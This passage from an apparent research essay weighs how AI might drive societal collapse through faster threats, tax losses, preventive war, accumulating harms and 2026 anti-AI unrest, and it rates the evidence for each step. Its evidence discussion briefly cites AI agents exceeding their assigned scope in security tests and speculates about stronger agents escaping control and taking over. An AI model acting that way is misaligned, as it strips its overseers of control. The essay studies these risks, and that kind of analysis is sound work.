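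Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each addition tends to bring less benefit for the resources it uses because societies choose the easiest solutions first. Between 1951 and 1966, for example, world food production rose by 34%, but spending on tractors rose by 63%, on nitrate fertilisers by 146% and on pesticides by 300%. A society that spends nearly everything on maintaining what it has may have no reserve when something goes wrong.

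AI could make this problem better or worse. Cheap AI labour might make a tax office or a water system cheaper to run, which would free money for emergencies. Tainter accepts that better information technology lowers the cost of organisation, but expects those gains to diminish as well.

Tainter also argued that a country could no longer collapse alone, because a neighbour would absorb it, a powerful state or lender would support it, or its own people would keep paying to sustain it. Somalia, which Kemp counts as a modern collapse, is a counterexample, since no neighbour absorbed it. But countries with working institutions could still send aid to Somalia, which would be much harder if many countries failed together.

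### From a hazard to an irreversible collapse

Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain of events that a disaster would have to complete before its effects became permanent:

1. AI contributes to a hazard.
2. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. People fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.
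7. The loss becomes permanent.

Each transition needs its own evidence, though some may happen together. To recover, people would need to rebuild only enough capacity for a viable human future, not today's governments and companies. A disaster could therefore kill millions and destroy several states without being irreversible.

The chain has six transitions. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chain would run to the end one time in 64. At 90% each, it would do so more than half the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a weakness that affects several transitions is so dangerous. A long blackout, for example, can make several transitions more likely at once by spreading the damage, stopping the phones that emergency services use and delaying rebuilding.

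The four main pathways differ in where they would be easiest to stop.

| | What starts it | How it spreads | What would have to fail | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats outpace defences | A new disease or digital attack | From person to person or through networks | Containment, treatment and repair | Good if enough skilled people can keep working |
| Economic shock | AI replaces many workers at once | Lower spending, unpaid debts and lost taxes | The ability to tax, borrow and pay people | Good, because farms and factories still work |
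| Preventive war | Fear of a rival's decisive lead | Retaliation and alliances | Deterrence and communication | Good after a limited war, doubtful after a large nuclear one |
| Combined harms | A shock to a weakened society | Each failure causes others | Spare capacity and cooperation | Poor if every possible helper is also in trouble |

### Threats that move faster than defences

The contrast Chan and colleagues draw between viruses and vaccines is partly about timing. AI might speed up the design of both, but it can do less to speed up the factories and clinics that only vaccines need.

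Suppose that designing a vaccine takes 100 days, and making and delivering it takes another 200. If AI cuts the design time to one day, people wait 201 days instead of 300. This would still help a great deal, because if cases doubled every 20 days, the outbreak would be about one thirtieth the size when the vaccine arrived. But if new threats appeared more often than every 200 days, each would arrive before people had finished responding to the last.

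Rules can add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. One possible reason was a rule that required 15 days' public notice. A government can change such a rule quickly, but only if someone notices the problem in time.

The order in which new abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that AI models with dangerous knowledge of biology might appear before adequate safeguards against misuse exist. They want governments to fund medical countermeasures and write emergency plans beforehand.

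Chan and colleagues point out that human procedures may slow defenders even in computer security, where the defence can also run at machine speed. A hospital might have to test an update and wait for a quiet night to install it, while an attacker needs no one's approval. The best-defended companies could keep up with attackers while small hospitals and town water companies fall behind.

Much else would have to go wrong before a faster threat caused a collapse. People can isolate the sick before a vaccine exists, and engineers can disconnect a damaged network. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that threats can grow faster than controls and remain manageable if the controls started with a large enough margin.

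The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet most kingdoms survived. This is strong evidence that heavy loss of life doesn't automatically destroy social order. But most of the survivors were farmers, while a modern city depends on a much smaller number of people who know how to run its water supply and power stations. A disease that kept those workers away from their jobs could damage social order more than we would expect from its death toll.

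### A sudden loss of wages and taxes

An intelligence explosion might give governments only months to adjust to a fall in labour's share of income, whereas the long decline so far has given them decades. A household that loses a wage buys less and may stop paying its mortgage. Shops then lose customers and banks lose money, so people whose jobs AI can't do may become unemployed as well. The government has to support more people while collecting less tax.

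How much less tax the government collects depends on where the money goes. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, and AI then replaces half of all paid work.

| | Wages | Profits taxed at home | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Output stays the same | 30 | 70 | 19.5 |
| Output grows by 30% | 30 | 100 | 24 |
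| Output stays the same, but the extra profit goes abroad | 30 | 40 | 15 |

In the third row, the country is 30% richer, but the government has no extra money to replace the lost wages. In the second row, the government could restore its revenue by raising the tax on profits from 15% to about 21%, but in the last row it would have to raise the rate to 37.5%, and more companies might leave. Countries that import AI services would therefore be in more danger than those that sell them.

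*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments try a universal basic income, but politics and corporate resistance to taxes keep it too small. The scenario is not a forecast, but the political obstacle is realistic, since even a modest tax increase needs a majority that agrees on who should pay.

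Unemployment threatens social order when the state can no longer pay the people who maintain that order. Istanbul's police are an extreme example. A government that can still borrow has time to reform its taxes, so the danger is greatest in a country already deep in debt whose lenders lose confidence as its tax revenue falls.

Economic shocks are also the easiest of these disasters to reverse, because they leave farms, power stations and machines intact. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but the country's institutions survived. Germany's democracy did not survive the same depression, but the state continued under a dictatorship. A failure to share AI's wealth could likewise lead to repression rather than collapse.

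### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A country that expects to become defenceless has a reason to fight while it still can. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one country gaining a decisive military lead might drive its rivals to attack first or threaten to. War could start even if the leading country had no plan to attack, because it couldn't prove that it would never use its advantage.

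A simple example shows how the decision depends on beliefs about the future. Two countries are in a dispute worth 100 points. The weaker one has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but the war would cost it 20 points in damage, so it can expect 30. If it waits and its rival gains a decisive lead, it can expect only 5. If the lead never appears, the two will settle and it will get 50. With q as the chance that the rival gains such a lead, war looks better when

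5q + 50(1 − q) < 30

This is true whenever q is above about 44%. The weaker country could therefore start a war over a lead that would never have appeared. But if war would cost it 50 points instead of 20, it could expect nothing from fighting and would always do better to wait. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war, so they should discourage such attacks unless the weaker side believes AI will soon make its nuclear weapons useless.

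States have sometimes attacked rivals to stop them from building nuclear weapons, but not always. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and no wider war followed. A strike on a rival's data centre might also avoid a wider war, but it would be less useful if the rival had copies of its models elsewhere.

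Leaders who had to decide quickly would be more likely to make mistakes. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks" (quoted in MacAskill and Moorhouse). Even with AI advisers, leaders would need time to talk to each other and question their first impressions.

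Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share reports of AI incidents, agree on early warning signs and practise their responses in war games. They also want research into how to verify agreements, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. These measures could stop the chain of events before the first attack. New technology could also help if it strengthened defence more than attack and left countries with less reason to strike early.

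If a war broke out, the chances of recovery would depend mostly on its scale. Japan and West Germany rebuilt within a few decades of 1945, with help from countries the war had damaged less. A large nuclear war might ruin harvests far from the fighting and leave few countries able to help.

### Many smaller harms at once

Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe could happen without a single decisive event, if moderate harms wear a society down until one more shock destroys it. This "accumulative" account requires neither superintelligence nor an AI takeover.

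She illustrates it with a "perfect storm" scenario. By 2040, manipulation, surveillance, insecure household devices and economic upheaval have left people poor and distrustful. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. People who have seen years of forged videos don't believe official instructions, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

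A simple model shows why gradual damage could have sudden effects. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of

1 / (1 − R)

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, one initial failure leads to an average total of two failures when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. At 1 or above, the model puts no limit on the total, though a real society would eventually run out of things that could fail. A society might not notice R rising from 0.5 to 0.9, because the effect would appear only after the next shock. Distrust, debt and dependence on the same software could all raise R, while repairs and spare parts lower it.

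An intelligence explosion would leave less time for those repairs. A society that can solve two serious problems a year can cope with twenty spread over a decade, but not with twenty in one year.

Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly reach the others, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic spread everywhere and disrupted trade, but it doesn't show that such a shock would cause collapse, because most governments kept working and the first vaccines arrived within a year. Connections also let countries help each other. For example, a country with a broken grid can import transformers if someone abroad can still make them.

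Jedlička's more basic criticism is that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only make matters worse, and the people in her scenario never effectively resist or correct what is happening. In reality, a series of cyberattacks might persuade a government to disconnect its power stations from the internet, and customers might abandon a product that kept failing. Public backlash could cause its own problems, but it makes a steady decline into collapse less likely.

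Kasirzadeh accepts that her account needs testing with simulations and real data. Critics might call it too complicated to predict anything, but she argues that the complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. This is sensible, but nobody yet knows which measurements would show that a society was close to the threshold. So far, the perfect storm account explains how a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

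### Emergencies and slow losses

Monitoring helps only if governments act on slow changes even during emergencies. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that they won't, because AI systems that select information for the attention it attracts would make dramatic events seem more important than slow changes, and institutions would shift money and staff toward the dramatic events.

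Institutions then lose expertise with each crisis. An economist who studies long-term risks leaves after too many interruptions, and an analyst who works on prevention has to join the emergency team. Eventually nobody remains who could plan for the next crisis. Rebuilding that expertise would take money from the response to the current emergency, so officials rely on AI systems instead. Those systems may keep following values that people chose decades earlier and no longer hold.

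In Sahoo's simulations, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from a model of a future government, and there is no data from real governments to check them against. Sahoo treats the delay as a failure because the outcome is the same, but ten extra years could be very valuable if people used them to find a better remedy.

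The argument also leads more directly to disempowerment than to collapse. In Sahoo's account, elections continue and budgets pass, but the real decisions move to AI systems. This process makes collapse more likely mainly by removing the experts who would maintain the other defences. A fast intelligence explosion might not leave decades for that expertise to erode, but a government facing a new emergency every week could neglect prevention for one crucial year.

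Disasters have often led governments to adopt better building codes, flood barriers and vaccination programmes, so attention to an emergency can lead to spending on prevention. Sahoo suggests making this more reliable by giving prevention a budget that politicians can't divert without a supermajority. Sahoo also wants some important decisions to require human deliberation, even when it is slower, so that people stay in practice.

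### Slow adoption, spare capacity and wealth

Slow adoption could soften the economic shock. A company may have an AI system that can do its accounts but still need a year to connect it to old software, satisfy its insurers and trust the results. If companies took anywhere from one to ten years to adopt AI, the job losses would put far less strain on households and tax offices than if they came all at once. But slow adoption also weakens defence against cyberattacks, because a hospital that is slow to replace its staff with AI is probably also slow to fix security flaws in its computers.

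Spare capacity can stop a failure from spreading. A hospital with empty beds can absorb an outbreak, and a city with a month of stored food can survive a broken supply chain. Competition tends to remove such reserves because they cost money every day and are rarely needed. AI could reduce them further by predicting normal demand so well that companies see no reason to hold extra stock.

AI could also provide a reserve workforce. A government can't train 10,000 more nurses or tax officials overnight, but it could quickly assign thousands of AI workers to process benefit claims or look for a fault in the grid. This reserve would be least reliable in a blackout, when people needed it most. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that institutions which depend on the same AI models or infrastructure can fail together. Paper records and staff who can work without AI would be slower but depend less on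 shared systems.

Wealth makes many disasters less deadly. In 2010, an earthquake in Haiti killed more than 100,000 people by most estimates, while a much stronger one in Chile killed about 500. Location explains part of the gap, but Chile could also afford strong buildings and had officials who enforced its building code. If AI made countries ten times richer, they could afford better hospitals, backup power lines and large food stores.

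But rich societies are also more specialised, and their people are less able to manage when the systems they depend on fail. Part of the new wealth would therefore have to be spent on protection against the dependence that came with it. If a few companies held most of that wealth, it would protect the public only if they or a government spent it on things people could use in an emergency.

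## Unrest caused by the expectation of superintelligence

Jedlička argued in August 2026 that a major upheaval could come before AI causes one directly, because people act on what they expect AI to do. A worker who expects a machine to take her job within two years may strike now, and a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence may take over its own AI companies. Either could happen even if superintelligence turned out to be decades away.

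### How a belief can confirm itself

Jedlička illustrates this with a bank run. Suppose a bank owes 100 customers $1,000 each. It has $20,000 in cash and loans that will eventually bring in $90,000, so it can pay everyone. But if it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only half their value. When 30 customers ask for their money, the bank pays 20 of them in cash and sells $20,000 of loans to pay the other ten. That leaves $70,000 in loans for 70 customers, which is just enough. If one more customer withdraws, someone who waited will lose money.

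A customer who expects more than 30 others to withdraw should therefore hurry to the bank too. If enough customers think this way, a bank that was sound that morning fails. The sociologist Robert Merton called such a belief a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, which makes it hard to tell afterward whether it was right. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still argue about how many of the repairs were necessary, because fixing the computers removed much of the evidence that they would have failed.

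Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could lead governments to speed up AI research for fear of falling behind, or to stop it for fear of the technology itself. His term "social singularity" refers to the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Ordinary protests and slow regulation don't qualify. But he doesn't say how large the change of direction has to be, so people could disagree about whether a social singularity had already begun.

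The comparison with a bank run is also limited, because expecting superintelligence can't create it in the way that withdrawals make a bank fail. Expecting conflict can more easily lead to conflict. An AI company that expects sabotage might hire guards and stop meeting its critics, who would then have more reason to be angry.

### From expectation to conflict

Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could turn expectations into conflict. The first is that people interpret AI in competing ways. Prominent researchers disagree about whether it will bring abundance or catastrophe, and many people in the debate have a financial stake in it. Protest may depend less on whether AI caused a company's layoffs than on whether the public blames AI for them. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, similarly suggests that the perceived effect of AI on jobs could matter more than the actual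 effect.

People who share an interpretation may then organise. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI companies, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or control over their lives. Each side would give the other a reason to recruit. He cites as a precedent Karl Marx's prediction of class conflict, which gave workers' movements a programme and their opponents something to organise against.

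Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

Reactions would also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's job protections and social security might soften the shock, while China's government can control both the use of AI and much of what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary rules. An upheaval might therefore stop AI development in one country but not in another, which would make a lasting change of direction harder.

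Finally, personal relationships with AI could push people towards either side. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with home robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. Someone who grows up with such a companion might later defend it politically. Others might feel that AI was watching them or telling them what to do, which could provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. The same person could love an AI companion and still fight AI at work.

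### Whether the gradual scenarios assume a passive public

Jedlička criticizes Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse, and he thinks the same objection applies to Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. Both accounts leave out negative feedback, such as protests that lead to laws against the harm that provoked them. Without it, Jedlička writes, people become "relatively static onlookers".

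This criticism is partly unfair. Riots do break out in Kasirzadeh's scenario, though they only add to the damage. She could reply that resistance doesn't always correct anything, since riots use up police time and public money that a weakened society needs elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues could expect widespread protest and still expect it to fail, because they think strikes and votes lose their force once institutions no longer need people.

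Kulveit and colleagues could also point to policing, since, as Jedlička notes, they assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a document showing that police already scan social media for posts against AI data centres. According to *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (SOFX, 2026), unpublished government reports warn that widespread use of AI could contribute to unrest and sometimes violence.

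This reply is strong for late unrest but weak for early unrest, because a social singularity would come before superintelligence, when governments still needed human police, soldiers and taxpayers, any of whom might side with the protesters. But AI would have harmed fewer people by then, so resistance would be most likely to succeed when most people still had little to resist and only their expectations could bring them to protest in large numbers.

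Another possible reply is that people who rely on AI for income, medical advice or companionship may dislike it and still not want anyone to turn it off. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. As Jedlička would expect, people evidently keep worrying about AI even when they use it. But they also keep using it, which is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' view.

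### What machine-breaking achieved

Jedlička's historical evidence comes from England. The Luddites were textile workers who began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where workers attacked machines for finishing cloth, and to Lancashire, where they attacked power looms. Some employers raised pay for a while, but the textile industry went on mechanising. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the courts hanged more than a dozen men.

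The Swing Riots, which began in 1830, achieved more. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work, and demanded higher wages. The authorities hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia. Many farmers nevertheless raised wages, and threshing machines were slow to return to the areas where labourers had destroyed them. The riots also alarmed politicians and probably helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote, though not the labourers.

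One likely reason for the difference is that farmers lost little by giving up threshing machines, because labour was so cheap. A textile manufacturer who gave up machines would have lost customers to rivals. AI companies are more like the manufacturer, which suggests that sabotage alone wouldn't stop them.

Both movements support Jedlička's claim that people rarely accept a disruptive technology quietly. They are weaker evidence for a social singularity, because the rioters were reacting to machines and hardship that already existed. Neither movement brought Britain close to collapse.

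### Public opinion in 2026

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in a late-September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said too slowly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. They also spoke to a Minnesota truck driver who can already picture self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night.

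*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, because the results of a single poll can depend on its wording. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is now more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

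Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably true, but the question was about what AI could "potentially" do, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. The poll doesn't show that 73% expect superintelligence or that they would act on that expectation.

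Attitudes are a poor guide to action in any case. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Jedlička cites, showed why in 1978 with a hypothetical crowd of 100 people. One will break a window unprompted, a second will join in after seeing one person do it, a third after seeing two, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person is replaced by someone who waits to see two others, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in, even though a poll would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

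### Protests, restrictions and violence

The largest protest movement against AI in 2026 opposes data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites a count of hundreds of local groups in 42 American states by the end of 2025. People complained about electricity bills, polluted water, noise and how few jobs the centres created. Data centres also faced protests in Malaysia and legal challenges in Spain.

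Because of this opposition, more than 500 American towns restrict the building of data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, and the state of New York announced a temporary halt to construction.

Little of this unrest seems to come from the expectation of superintelligence. The Soufan Center's study of online comments found mostly economic and quality-of-life complaints. The photograph published with Ortutay and Sanders's story showed only "a small group" calling for restrictions outside the New York City council's hearing on AI safety on 5 October. Expectations may have had more influence inside the industry. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the top AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump objected that China might gain an advantage, so people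 are already using the expectation of powerful AI to argue both for slowing down and for speeding up.

There has been some violence. On 6 April, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then tried to force his way into the company's headquarters.

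The Altman case fits Jedlička's argument better than anything else in the record. According to the Soufan Center, the suspect's online posts progressed from an interest in AI safety to fear of human extinction and then to praise of martyrdom. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and the group distanced itself from the attack. The case was still unresolved when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health had emerged at a court appearance in July. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that two incidents don't amount to a unified movement.

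### A scenario that moved share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a lesser-known investment research firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It describes a scenario in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers by 2028 that consumer spending collapses. American share prices fell the next day. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, considered the essay the main cause, although Citrini had clearly stated that it wasn't a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this may have been the first time a self-published work of fiction helped to cause a market dip.

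The essay was not the only explanation for the fall in share prices. TheStreet Pro reports that financial journalists spent most of that day blaming news about Trump's tariffs, though its own columnist thought fear of AI contributed more. There is no way to know what would have happened without the essay. Investors had also sold shares over AI several times in the previous year, so Citrini may have focused a fear they already had.

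Even so, this is good evidence that a story about future AI can affect decisions within a day, but much weaker evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company whose shares fall still has its customers and staff, whereas a bank that has paid out its cash has nothing left to lend. The essay's predictions would have started to fulfil themselves only if lower share prices had led companies to cut the jobs and spending that it described. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that within days the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, in which it accused the essay's writers of ignoring basic economics.

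### Correction or collapse

Unrest can destroy a society's institutions or force them to fix a problem before it gets worse. An analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point finds that in past episodes of anti-technology violence, people thought that a technology was doing concentrated harm, that institutions offered them no remedy, and that they could identify who was responsible. Governments can change the second of these conditions most easily. If people who fear AI can win a vote, a lawsuit or a strike, they have less reason to turn to violence.

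The towns that restricted data centres show that legal opposition can work. But Tom's Hardware reports that councils have closed their meetings to public comment as officials face death threats, and *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests of residents at public meetings. This could become a cycle in which threats lead officials to shut people out and people who feel shut out make more threats. Two extremism researchers interviewed by The National (2026) want officials to avoid this by listening to opponents. One, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, adds that regulating AI isn't the same as giving in to extremists.

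A ban on new data centres leaves existing services running, but an attack on a working data centre can interrupt them. When protesters in Nepal burned down a data centre in Kathmandu, they disrupted internet access across the country. They were protesting about problems such as corruption and unemployment, and it wasn't an AI data centre, but the fire shows how a small crowd can damage something that millions of people rely on. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran on AI, similar sabotage could start the chain of failures that Kasirzadeh fears.

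If unrest were working as a correction, attacks should also become rarer once the government gave way and new rules were in force, and the losing side should accept the rules while campaigning to change them. If each concession led new opponents to disobey, the country would be closer to breaking down. Jedlička points out that a failed revolt could also strengthen the existing order for decades. Society would then remain stable, but people might lose their influence sooner than if they had never rebelled.

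By these standards, the American unrest of 2026 looks more like a correction. Most of it is legal, it has changed local rules, and essential services have kept running. But a town that refuses a data centre mainly protects its own water and electricity. The company can build in another county or country, and the research that might lead to superintelligence can continue there.

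## How much of this is evidence and how much is speculation

Protests and local laws are observable now, but most of the causal chain lies in the future, so people who argue for it must combine observations with forecasts, equations and stories. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, each further from direct evidence than the one before. For example, researchers have observed AI agents acting outside their assigned scope. The claim that stronger agents will do this in ways people can't stop is an extrapolation. Permanent loss of control would be an existential outcome, and nobody has observed anything like it.

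### Measurements, trends, models and stories

The main evidence for each step can be sorted a little more finely.

| | Measured | Extrapolated from a trend | Derived from a model | Analogy or fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028 | Progress is ten times faster 17 months after full automation | The events of 1925 to 2025 in ten years |
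| Lost influence | US labour share at a record low | Computers match the capacity of all human brains in 12 to 17 years | Labour's share falls towards zero | Oil states |
| Takeover | Agents exceed their scope in security tests | Stronger agents escape control | A small lead grows into dominance | Evolution, horses, past coups |
| Lost judgment | AI changes opinions, but most of the effect fades | Larger models persuade better | Accurate advice destroys shared knowledge | The story of Sarah |
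| Breakdown of order | No case caused by AI | Almost nothing | Small failures multiply | Past collapses, the "perfect storm" |
| Early unrest | Polls, protests, some violence | Wider concern leads to revolt | Granovetter's crowd | Bank runs, machine-breaking |

The evidence is strongest for fast AI progress and weakest for the breakdown of order. Even where there are measurements, most are of something easier to measure than the claim itself. For example, labour's share of income is a poor guide to political influence, and doctors' skill at finding growths in the bowel is weak evidence of how well they judge politicians.

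Extrapolations depend on which part of a trend is assumed to continue. Chan and colleagues base their date of mid-2028 on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. That length used to double every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. An eightfold increase takes nine months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower rate. Chan and colleagues also report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can replace that text with practice in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may need slow experiments.

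A model shows what follows from its assumptions. Chan and colleagues admit that they don't know how to measure "software quality", the central quantity in their model, because it has to combine cheaper AI with more capable AI. The existing estimates of r measure how efficiently companies train models, but the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. Economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

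*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment, which appeared about two weeks before a planned share sale meant to value the company at $1.4 trillion. This is a reason to want a second assessment, though it doesn't show that METR was wrong. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027 or 2028, mainly because of METR's result. Treating the assessment and the new forecasts as separate evidence therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

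### The objection that none of it has happened

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) checks the classic argument that AI threatens human extinction against the record of 2023 to 2025. It finds no sustained self-improvement by AI, no strategic awareness and no deadly misalignment that resists correction, and it concludes that the warnings mainly distract people from other problems. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. Newport thinks AI companies avoid this problem by assuming their models will solve it, an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

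The results of 2026 have weakened both objections. AI now speeds up AI research in at least one leading company, and it has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. An old idea can also be correct. But the objections are right about the later steps. No one has shown that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, and superhuman ability in mathematics doesn't amount to superhuman ability in nearly everything.

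People who expect superintelligence soon make claims about the direction of AI and about its speed and scale, and *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) treats these separately. Someone can accept that AI will do more and more AI research and still doubt that this will produce a century of progress in a decade. Most of the evidence from 2026 supports the claims about direction. The fear of social breakdown depends much more on speed, because slower change would give people time to adapt.

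### Whether long chains multiply doubt

A common argument against the scenarios is that too many things have to go wrong. If a chain has five steps and each has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 8%

If each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a 59% chance. Someone might describe either 90% or a somewhat lower figure as "probably", so small differences in confidence about each step can turn a remote danger into a likely one.

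Published estimates show how quickly the probability falls when several uncertain steps must all happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave an accelerating software loop a 50% chance, and the essay on epistemic collapse put the chance of such a collapse at 70% if an intelligence explosion happened. If both estimates refer to the same explosion, the combined chance is 35%, which doesn't yet account for whether societal collapse would follow.

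The multiplication is correct only if each number already takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In a fragile world, where institutions adapt badly, each step has a 90% chance. In a resilient world, each has a 30% chance. The average is 60%, but the chance of all five steps is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

This is almost four times the original answer. The first step is some evidence that people live in the fragile world, so once it has happened, the chance of the second step rises from 60% to 75%. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards with shared weaknesses are linked in the same way.

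Several routes may also lead to disaster. If three independent routes each had an 8% chance of doing so, the chance of disaster would be about 22%. The real routes aren't independent, because several need fast AI progress, so the combined chance would probably be lower.

But some steps make others less likely, so the links between steps don't always raise the overall probability. A regime that locked in its power could prevent collapse for a long time, and early unrest could slow AI development before people lost their influence. The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. A sceptic can lower the overall probability by dividing one step into three and giving each an 80% chance, even though nothing in the world has changed.

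Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* accounts for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. His best estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he argues that such averages mislead, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That is useful, but the average still matters for decisions. If there were a 90% chance that the risk was 1% and a 10% chance that it was 50%, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 5.9%, and an insurer who charged for the most likely value of 1% would charge too little.

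### What nobody can foresee

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but 2023 passed without it. He also argued that existing ways of understanding the world would fail once superhuman intelligence arrived, so people couldn't foresee what came next. If he was right, nobody can be confident that it would destroy society, or that it would leave society safe and rich.

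People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the details. A beginner playing chess against Stockfish can't guess its moves but can be nearly certain of losing, because she knows the program is built to win. Nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have, so MIRI relies on the argument that almost any large goal calls for more resources and control. Bales found that this argument doesn't by itself show that people would lose power.

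Vinge's limit also affects some steps much more than others. Job losses, unrest and preventive war could all come before superintelligence, and they depend on how workers, banks and governments behave, about which there is plenty of evidence. It is much harder to know how a superintelligence would treat a power grid, or whether a regime it supported would last for a thousand years.

Not knowing how likely disaster is doesn't make its probability 50%. That figure comes from giving equal chances to "disaster" and "no disaster". Giving equal chances to extinction, collapse, disempowerment and none of these raises the probability of disaster to 75%, only because the possibilities are divided differently and without any new evidence about AI.

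### Whether the probabilities have any basis

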